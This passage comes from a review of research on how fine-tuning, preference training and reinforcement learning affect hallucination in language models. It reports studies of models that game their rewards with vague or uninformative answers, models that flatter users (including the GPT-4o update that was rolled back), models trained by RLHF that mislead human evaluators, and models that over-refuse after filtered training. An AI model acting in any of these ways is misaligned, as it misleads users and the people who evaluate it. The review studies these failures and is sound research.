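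$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the dataset made up of known examples the model has learned, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. When half the dataset is known and half is unknown, learning the unknown half should lower the score by about 4 points. The measured fall was 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On HighlyKnown questions, which the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

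Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For example, learning unknown answers to "Where is this place?" could make the model worse at answering "Who founded this company?". The effect per unknown fact was smaller on these questions, with a coefficient of 3.0 instead of 8.3. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman had predicted. However, they tested only one model, and a fall in accuracy on known facts could have other causes.

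In their experiments, training only on the facts the model knew best (HighlyKnown) also gave lower accuracy than training on MaybeKnown facts, at 40.5% compared with 43.6%. The model seems to need training in retrieving facts it knows less well.

### Learning new facts and forgetting old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat hallucination after fine-tuning as forgetting. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four kinds, such as the country a place is in or the language of a written work. They kept other HighlyKnown facts out of training to see what the model would forget.

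In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. The fall stopped once the model had learned nearly all of the new facts. Accuracy did not decline in a model trained only on the known facts, so the new facts rather than fine-tuning itself caused the drop.

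Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of it with self-distillation, which keeps a model close to an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one pass on the known facts, froze a copy, and continued on all 16,000 facts with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes drift from the frozen copy, much like the penalty in RLHF. With this term, accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned almost as many new facts as without it.

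| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| SFT of the attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

LoRA, a popular method among teams with small budgets, trains small added components and leaves the original weights unchanged. It reduced the forgetting by only about a third at the best setting Kaplan and colleagues tried.

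Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while the feed-forward layers between them seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers, with the rest of the network frozen, let the model learn the format without learning the new facts, and it forgot very little. Training only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as ordinary SFT. A team that only wants a certain tone or answer format could therefore freeze most of the network. However, in two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training all of the attention layers still caused forgetting. Avoiding this required training just one of the matrices inside those layers.

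Self-distillation carried over better to the two larger models. Compared with a model trained only on known facts, they lost 11 to 12 points under ordinary SFT and 2 to 3 points with self-distillation. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model only half-knew, labeled MaybeKnown. In the small model, it fell from about 64% to 43% on these facts under ordinary SFT and to about 58% with self-distillation.

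Real training data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of general instructions and answers. They then tested it on 229 facts it had known well before this training. The highest accuracy in any run was 86.9%. Ordinary SFT ended 7.4 points below that, self-distillation 1.7 points and attention-only training 0.9 points. A judge model preferred the SFT model's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time, compared with 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training, but these rates vary by a point or two from run to run.

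The Alpaca result is weaker evidence for self-distillation than it looks. Ordinary SFT itself reached the peak of 86.9%, after its third pass over the data. Stopping there would have preserved more facts than either remedy did at the end of training. Ordinary SFT lost only 2.6 points compared with the model before any fine-tuning.

### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues then asked why new facts displace old ones. They invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases.

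Training on a million new facts about places with name-like labels lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. If the loss came only from limited capacity, a million identifiers should have done about as much harm as a million names.

Kaplan and colleagues tested intermediate cases by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before training, they measured how close the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real city names. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the model forgot more when trained on names whose representations were closer to those of real city names.

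| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities (maximum 1) | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, in which each subject has a vector $k$ that retrieves its answer. A training step that teaches "Bergadena is in Greece" also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, by roughly

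$$\Delta s = \eta\, a\, \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $a$ depends only on the answers involved, and the last term measures how much the two vectors overlap. If the overlap is large, many such steps can eventually push "Greece" above "Italy". A random identifier pushes just as hard but overlaps less with Milan. The account is a simplification that predicts which facts will suffer more, and it doesn't predict by how much.

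The test with 10,000 invented places suggests that self-distillation works by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy over Greece. Applying the penalty only to the 76 tokens most likely under the frozen copy of the model at each position cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation teaches guessing, because both kinds of invented place exposed the model to the same number of unknown facts, yet only one kind did serious damage. This is convincing for the errors they counted, which were on facts the model once knew, but Schulman's argument predicts confident guesses about facts it never knew. Every demonstration gave an answer, even in the known-only condition, so all of their models got the same training in answering every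 question. A habit of guessing learned from codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee" also might not spread to ordinary questions, because they look so different.

### Guesses about facts the model never knew

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the prediction about guessing directly. They start from the observation that a model which can't work out the right answers to a group of training questions can still reduce its loss by giving all of them the same well-chosen blind guess:

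$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P,\, s_i)$$

Here $P$ is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, which doesn't depend on the question, and $s_i$ is the target answer or the reward for example $i$. In SFT, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to this guess whenever it was given an unfamiliar question.

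Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Meta's open model, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the familiar questions kept that spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, while the model trained on the second moved towards an even split between B and C. Nothing else differed between the training sets, so the unfamiliar examples must have determined how the models guessed.

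Kang and colleagues compared three sets of demonstrations using open trivia questions. A model trained on the right answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions instead gave that response more often as familiarity fell. A third model was trained on the same number of refusals, assigned to random questions, and its refusal rate did not depend on what it knew. That is close to what the mixture formula for imitating a better-informed expert predicts.

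These experiments support Schulman's account of guessing but not Goldberg's conclusion that SFT can't fix it. SFT fixed much of the guessing once the researchers had sorted the questions by familiarity. The experiments compare models fine-tuned on different sets of answers with each other, not with the model before fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much guessing SFT adds. The conference version of the paper (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) reports further experiments with a different model, Mistral 7B, that support the same hypothesis.

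The same rule held for reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When they also took away 3 points for declining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, which was sensible because a blind guess among four options loses only 1.75 points on average. When they changed only that penalty to zero, the model declined instead.

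### Reward models that guess

A reward model is itself a fine-tuned language model, and its scores can also be guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. At test time, the models rated unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar answers in their training data had been correct, and as false if all had been false.

A reward model that scores answers too high is more dangerous than one that scores them too low, because reinforcement learning then rewards the model being trained for inventing details. This can easily happen by accident when the rated answers come from a stronger model. Many of those answers contain true statements that the reward model can't verify, so it learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Kang and colleagues avoid this by collecting the rated answers from the same base model that the reward model is built on.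 That model is mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learns to give claims about them low scores.

The experiments compared the two approaches on writing short biographies and summaries of film and book plots. An automatic checker, FActScore, split each text into separate claims and looked for evidence to support each one.

| Training method | True claims, biographies | True claims, plots |
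|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on the base model's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The cautious reward model reduced false claims without reducing the number of true ones. The SFT model, when asked about *Sam and Friends*, a little-known puppet show, invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the model trained with the cautious reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets. Reinforcement learning beat SFT with either reward model, but on biographies nearly two thirds of the gain depended on how the reward model scored claims about unfamiliar facts. A bank that bought a general-purpose reward model would probably get one that scores such claims too highly, since it would not have been trained on the bank's fees.

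### Demonstrations from people and from the model itself

A developer can replace an unfamiliar answer to a short factual question with "I don't know", but longer answers mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written responses and then asked it for biographies. The model's FActScore, the percentage of its claims that had support, was 53.1 before fine-tuning, when it was prompted with five examples, and 44.7 after SFT.

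The SFT model wrote longer biographies, with more correct facts (21.1 per biography, up from 15.3) but also about twice as many errors (26.8, up from 13.5). Part of the drop in accuracy therefore came from imitating people's habit of giving detailed answers.

Lin and colleagues then had the base model write its own answers to the training instructions, with a few human responses as a guide. A model fine-tuned on these answers had a FActScore of 48.5, but a judge model preferred its responses to those of the ordinary SFT model only 48.1% of the time. They got better results on both measures by using the model's own answers for instructions that called for facts and human answers for everything else, such as stories. This gave a FActScore of 49.5 and a preference rate of 51.2%.

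A smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B may be more relevant to domain teams. When Lin and colleagues gave the base model retrieved documents, its FActScore on biographies rose from 39.1 to 55.4. They then fine-tuned a model on these biographies and tested it without documents. It scored 35.7, slightly below the 37.9 of a model trained on biographies written without documents, even though its training data was much more accurate.

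The same mistake did far more harm with DPO. The score fell to 23.5 when the preferred biographies were written from documents and the rejected ones from memory. It rose to 41.6 when the model wrote both biographies in each pair from memory and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred. Preference data can therefore do more harm than demonstrations if the preferred answers contain facts the model has no way of knowing. A team could easily make this error if it had a large model write the training answers using the bank's documents, and then left those documents out of the training examples.

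### Fitting demonstrations to what the model knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compare several ways of keeping demonstrations within a model's knowledge. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, splits a human-written answer into separate claims. For each claim that depends on knowledge, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each of them twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. Recall Rewrite kept about 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge.

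Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 examples and fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the result. They tested the model on biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the other two figures.

| Demonstrations | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 | 4 |
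| Base model's own answers for factual requests (FLAME) | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 | 6 |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia (Evidence Rewrite) | 3,663 | 42.3% | 5,000 | 6 |
| Human answers minus low-probability claims (UNITcut) | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 | 3 |
| Human answers minus claims the model can't recall (Recall Rewrite) | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also removed half of the supported ones, and the model refused to write about half of the people. The losses were smaller on a broader test of 500 people, places and other subjects. The share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, while the model refused 55 times and made about a quarter fewer supported claims. The study's main FActScores for biographies, 34.1 before and 76.4 after, overstate the improvement because a refusal counts as a perfect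 answer.

UNITcut may be the better choice for an assistant that has to be useful, because it cut unsupported claims by about a third and lost almost no supported ones. FLAME's method did not help here, perhaps because a 4-billion-parameter model makes many more mistakes in its own answers than Llama 2 70B does, and is then trained on those mistakes.

To isolate the cause, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the demonstrations while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. When the demonstrations contained only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5% with half known and half unknown claims, and 39.1% with only unknown claims. Nearly all of the benefit came from removing the remaining half of the unknown claims, so a team that can only filter its data roughly may gain little.

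All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the model refused 214 biography requests after training on the first set, 13 after the second and 4 after the third. This fits Kang and colleagues' explanation that a model learns to refuse when it is unsure if the unfamiliar material in its training data always comes with a refusal, but not if some of that material also appears in confident answers.

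Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse when it should have answered. On one set of questions, half of them about things that don't exist, the share of unanswerable questions it refused rose from 50.7% to 79.1%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 67.7% to 62.6%. In an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing. Its average score on four general benchmarks fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

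Becker and colleagues also compared their SFT method, Recall Rewrite, with reward-based training. The developers of OLMo 3 7B published versions of the model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The share of supported claims in biographies was 30.7% after SFT, 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same base model, reached 47.3% with SFT alone. On the broader test it reached 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the best official version. The training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it suggests that careful SFT can match much of what the later stages add. The official DPO version also refused 200 biographies, compared with 9 for the official SFT version, so a large part of the gain from reward-based training again came from declining to answer.

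*PRISM*, by Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) of Tencent, changes the loss and leaves the demonstrations as they are. An automatic step marks the factual claims in each demonstration and rates how well supported they are. For tokens in weakly supported claims, training adds a penalty proportional to $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token. The penalty is small when $p$ is low and large when $p$ is close to 1. It applies only if the token is already the model's most probable one and would remain so after the correction, to avoid pushing the model towards another invented answer.

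Xu and colleagues' method raised the average over three factual tests modestly, from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B, and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the Qwen3 4B experiments, making the penalty five times as strong lowered the average on general tasks from 77.1 to 73.3, below plain SFT. Unlike the other remedies, this method was tested with reference text or retrieved passages supplied. There may have been less to gain because the models could read the answers.

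### Assistants trained to memorise their field

Training a model to recite an organization's own fees or product details is close to the worst case in these experiments, because nearly every fact is new to the model. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that how the new facts are distributed also matters. They created biographies of invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. Before fine-tuning, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about some of these people.

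When every fine-tuning example about one attribute, such as a person's university, was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for people it already knew fell by more than half. Accuracy on other attributes and on real-world questions also fell. A small number of new facts did little harm if the data also contained known facts about the same attribute, but a great deal if it did not. Dang and colleagues traced this harm to the models paying less attention to the person's name and relying more on the surrounding wording of the question. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and reduced the errors.

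A bank's early-repayment fees would form such a category. The bank's products also tend to have similar names, and Kaplan and colleagues found the most interference when names were similar. Stopping training early would protect the model's older knowledge, but only because the model would not yet have learned the fees. Self-distillation is the most promising way to teach the fees while protecting that knowledge, although the evidence comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

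In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) built something close to a real memorising assistant by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. GPT-4 rated about 82% of the model's test answers as correct, but the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Almost half of the correct answers contained extra details, and the answers were nearly twice as long as the reference answers. The model was unreliable when tested on reasoning about the library's new function names. The study was small, used an old model, and did not include a comparison with a model that could look the functions up.

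An assistant that answers from supplied documents may avoid most of these problems. Demonstrations that include the fee schedule give the model little reason to store the fee, so training on them should interfere less with older facts. None of these experiments tested this. Even Xu and colleagues, who supplied passages in their tests, trained on ordinary chat data. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same unfamiliar questions and answers, one with the source passages and one without, and count how many old facts each copy forgets. It would also need to omit the relevant passage from some test questions, to see whether the copy trained with passages still makes up a fee when the passage is missing.

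## Comparisons of supervised and reward-based training on general-purpose models

The experiments on unfamiliar facts mostly compared one set of demonstrations with another. Testing whether reward-based training makes a model more truthful than SFT requires training the same model both ways, as OpenAI did in 2022 with InstructGPT. RLHF made the models much better at avoiding popular falsehoods, but it also made them invent more details when working from a supplied text.

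### The InstructGPT results

OpenAI built both the SFT model and InstructGPT from GPT-3. Human raters checked the models on "closed-domain" requests, such as summaries and questions about a passage, where the answer should contain nothing absent from the input. They counted any invented information as a hallucination. OpenAI's announcement post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, reports hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues puts InstructGPT slightly higher, at 21%. By either figure, InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, hallucinated more than twice as often as the SFT model.

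These rates come from summaries, closed-domain questions and extraction tasks, which made up less than 9% of customers' prompts, and the researchers had to pool models of three sizes to get enough ratings. Their automatic tests of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, show a similar difference between answering from memory and answering from a text.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
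|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC, reading a passage | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |

TruthfulQA contains 817 closed-book questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. About half of the SFT model's answers were true, but many of those were uninformative. RLHF raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 27% to 75%.

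The prompts in the two reading tests include an instruction to reply "Not in background" or "I don't know" if the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the tests resemble the work of a document-based assistant. Scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, and extra words lower them. RLHF on its own scored 14 points lower than SFT on SQuAD 2.0, though some of the drop may reflect longer answers rather than worse reading. Ouyang and colleagues recovered this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage, which is how they made InstructGPT.

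The gain on TruthfulQA also depended on the prompt and model size. When the researchers gave the models six solved examples and told them to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 85% of the large SFT model's answers were true, compared with 61% of InstructGPT's. The SFT model scored higher mostly by giving uninformative answers. At 1.3 billion parameters, 28.5% of InstructGPT's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 26.7% of the SFT model's.

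The extra inventions probably stem from OpenAI's instructions to its labellers, who put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A reward model fitted to the earlier judgements could easily have learned to score a fuller summary with one invented detail above a plain, accurate one. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time.

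RLHF therefore doesn't reduce hallucination on every kind of task. The TruthfulQA result is consistent with Schulman's argument that imitation teaches a model to guess, but that argument concerns answers from memory. A bank's assistant that quotes a fee schedule is doing a closed-domain task, and on those tasks the SFT model was more faithful to the text. The comparison is old, and its reward wasn't designed to check answers against a text, so a reward that does this could still produce better results.

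### Reasoning models and hallucination

Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The rewards usually come from automatic checks of mathematics and code. Two 2025 studies examined how this training affects answers to factual questions and reached opposite conclusions.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two closed-book question sets. It groups the models by how their developers trained them to reason.

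| Reasoning training | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| SFT only, on a stronger model's reasoning | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |

All four models that went through both stages improved. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, scoring 28.5% on SimpleQA compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models that went through only one stage mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues found that these models often repeated the same flawed line of thought in different words. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also tended to give final answers that didn't match their own reasoning. In both groups, the probability a model assigned to its answer became a poorer guide to whether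 the answer was right.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models on three other benchmarks and found much more hallucination in the reasoning model of each pair. They blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. If $p$ is the chance that the model gets a question right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the size of the random variation in each training update, relative to the average update, is

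$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

For a question the model gets right once in a hundred attempts, the standard deviation of the reward is about ten times its average. Most attempts teach the model nothing, and the occasional success changes it a lot. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it never earns a reward, so training does not correct the answer. Nothing discourages false statements in the reasoning either. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

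The training order explains part of the disagreement. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models are distilled models, which learned by SFT to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Yao and colleagues also found that such models tend to lose accuracy. The results for these four models are therefore evidence against a kind of SFT, although Li and Ng present them as part of a case against reinforcement learning.

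But the two studies also disagree on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a pair they both tested, so the difference has to come from the tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall of obscure facts, which a long chain of thought may help. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats misconceptions, and a version of HaluEval in which the model has to decide which of two answers is correct. In that version of HaluEval, extra reasoning gives the model more chances to switch from the right answer to the wrong one. Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results show that some reasoning models answer more questions correctly, but not whether those models guess less often when they lack the answer.

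Their comparison of training orders is also uneven, because they compared most of the models in the successful group with instruct models but the others mainly with base models. The one exception in the successful group, GLM-4-Z1-32B, was compared with its base model and also improved, which gives the finding some support.

The reward probably matters more than the order. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a plain right-or-wrong reward with other methods and found that it gave the highest accuracy but also a high rate of hallucination, and that the model stopped abstaining. The scoring rule for abstention predicts this result when wrong answers are not penalized. To reduce hallucination, Li and Ng keep reinforcement learning but change the reward, adding or subtracting credit for each sentence of the reasoning depending on whether supplied evidence supports or contradicts it. They report fewer hallucinations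 and better performance in mathematics.

A team building a domain-specific assistant is more likely to encounter these effects when choosing a model than when training one. Distilled reasoning models are attractive starting points because they are small and free. But the distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B answered only 47.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 63.2% for the original. If the assistant is given retrieved documents to answer from, the team might not notice this loss until retrieval fails.

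### A reward for avoiding false claims

If the reward is the problem, a reward for truthfulness should work better. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* on Qwen3-8B, which its developer had already fully trained. They took factual questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected web pages about each one. During training, Qwen3-8B answered the questions without seeing the pages, and a larger model compared each whole answer with relevant passages from the pages. The answer received a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicted the passages and 0 otherwise.

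They compared training on this "binary" reward with four alternatives. For SFT, Qwen3-8B generated eight answers to each question and was trained on the most accurate one. For DPO, it was trained on pairs of its own answers that differed in accuracy. The other two alternatives used reinforcement learning, one with a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward and the other with a score from VeriScore, which checks answers claim by claim, as FActScore does.

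| Training added to Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score for general chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

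The researchers also used VeriScore to choose the training answers for SFT and DPO, so three of the rows differ mainly in the training method. With the same checker, SFT cut false claims in long answers by 1 point, DPO by 8.5 points and reinforcement learning by 21. This is some of the clearest evidence for reward-based training for closed-book truthfulness. Chen and colleagues note that the SFT and DPO data came from a single round of answers by the original model and included its errors. When well over half of a model's claims are false, even the best of eight answers contains many mistakes to copy.

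However, the comparison used a weak version of SFT. The SFT model wasn't trained to decline questions it couldn't answer, which was the step that made SFT effective in the experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. *TruthRL* also found that SFT methods that account for what the model knows reduce hallucination a great deal, with little or no loss of accuracy. A fair comparison would train the SFT model on demonstrations that account for what it knows.

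The model trained with the binary reward improved mainly by leaving things out. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, it declined to answer 55% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. Under the scoring used for the hypothetical bank assistants, this is a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twentieth of the credit for a right one. When the researchers made the model guess, it did as well as before training, so the training had not removed its knowledge.

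The binary reward is the same for "I don't know" as for a correct answer, so a model trained on the reward alone would decline every question. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps it answering. When Chen and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if the score on a general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the final model kept its other skills. A bank that used such a reward would have to monitor refusals as carefully as errors.

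The model trained with VeriScore as its reward made far fewer false claims, but its score for general chat fell by 12.5 points. It had learned to game the reward in a different way, by writing true statements that were vague or didn't address the question.

A smaller test in *Features as Rewards* (2026), which builds rewards from interpretability research, is consistent with Chen and colleagues' comparison. SFT on examples of corrected and retracted claims reduced hallucination less than a third as much as reinforcement learning did in the main setting. The researchers ran the SFT model only once and didn't complete its evaluation, so the ratio is rough.

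### Training for approval

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding general quality raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. Correcting a factual error in one sample answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Detail and coverage affected the score much more. Human raters have a similar weakness, and classic RLHF optimizes for their ratings.

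The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* uses the term over-optimisation for training a model too far towards an imperfect goal. Early in training, a higher score on that goal usually means better answers. Later, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

A common result of RLHF is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) lists it as the main way that RLHF causes hallucination, since the model often pleases its evaluators at the expense of the truth. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm paying off my mortgage next week, and I know there's no fee for that, right?" A sycophantic assistant agrees, even if it would have stated the 2% fee when asked neutrally.

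Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five leading chatbots, which would often abandon a correct answer when the user challenged it. In the human comparisons that developers use to train reward models, agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement-learning stage, so SFT and pretraining probably contribute to it.

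RLHF can also make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the model more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming tasks. The result on long passages should worry a bank, because its reviewers also have to check answers against long documents in a hurry. If those reviewers also supplied the preference data, RLHF would reward the errors they missed.

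On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become flattering and far too ready to agree. OpenAI said that several changes had combined badly, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

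Domain teams may also be tempted to train on customer ratings, which are free and arrive every day. But customers can't tell whether a fee is correct when they rate an answer, and they will tend to like being told there is no fee. Using only SFT avoids adding pressure toward such answers, but it doesn't remove what the instruct model already learned from its developer's raters.

### New instructions for familiar puzzles

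The other claim for reward-based training is that it carries over better to unfamiliar problems. The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, which used two tasks. In General Points, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was finding a route through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

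Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning. With text versions of the tasks, reinforcement learning raised success under the new card values from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In navigation, reinforcement learning raised success under the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while more SFT lowered it to 1.3%. The pattern was the same when the model worked from images. They also found that reinforcement learning needed the initial SFT stage, which taught the model to produce answers in a stable format.

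In October 2025, Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced the collapse in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and offered a simpler explanation. Every demonstration in such experiments carries the same instructions, so the model can reach a perfect training score without using them. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use numbers instead. The SFT model based on Qwen2.5-7B failed every time. But when the researchers gave it the new instructions and scored its answers as if the old commands still applied, it succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old commands.

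The researchers remedied this by varying the instructions. In each training example, they replaced the four commands with random words and defined them in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations that included the reasoning behind each move. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of new commands and three kinds of harder puzzle.

| Training | Original puzzles | New commands | Harder puzzles |
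|---|---|---|---|
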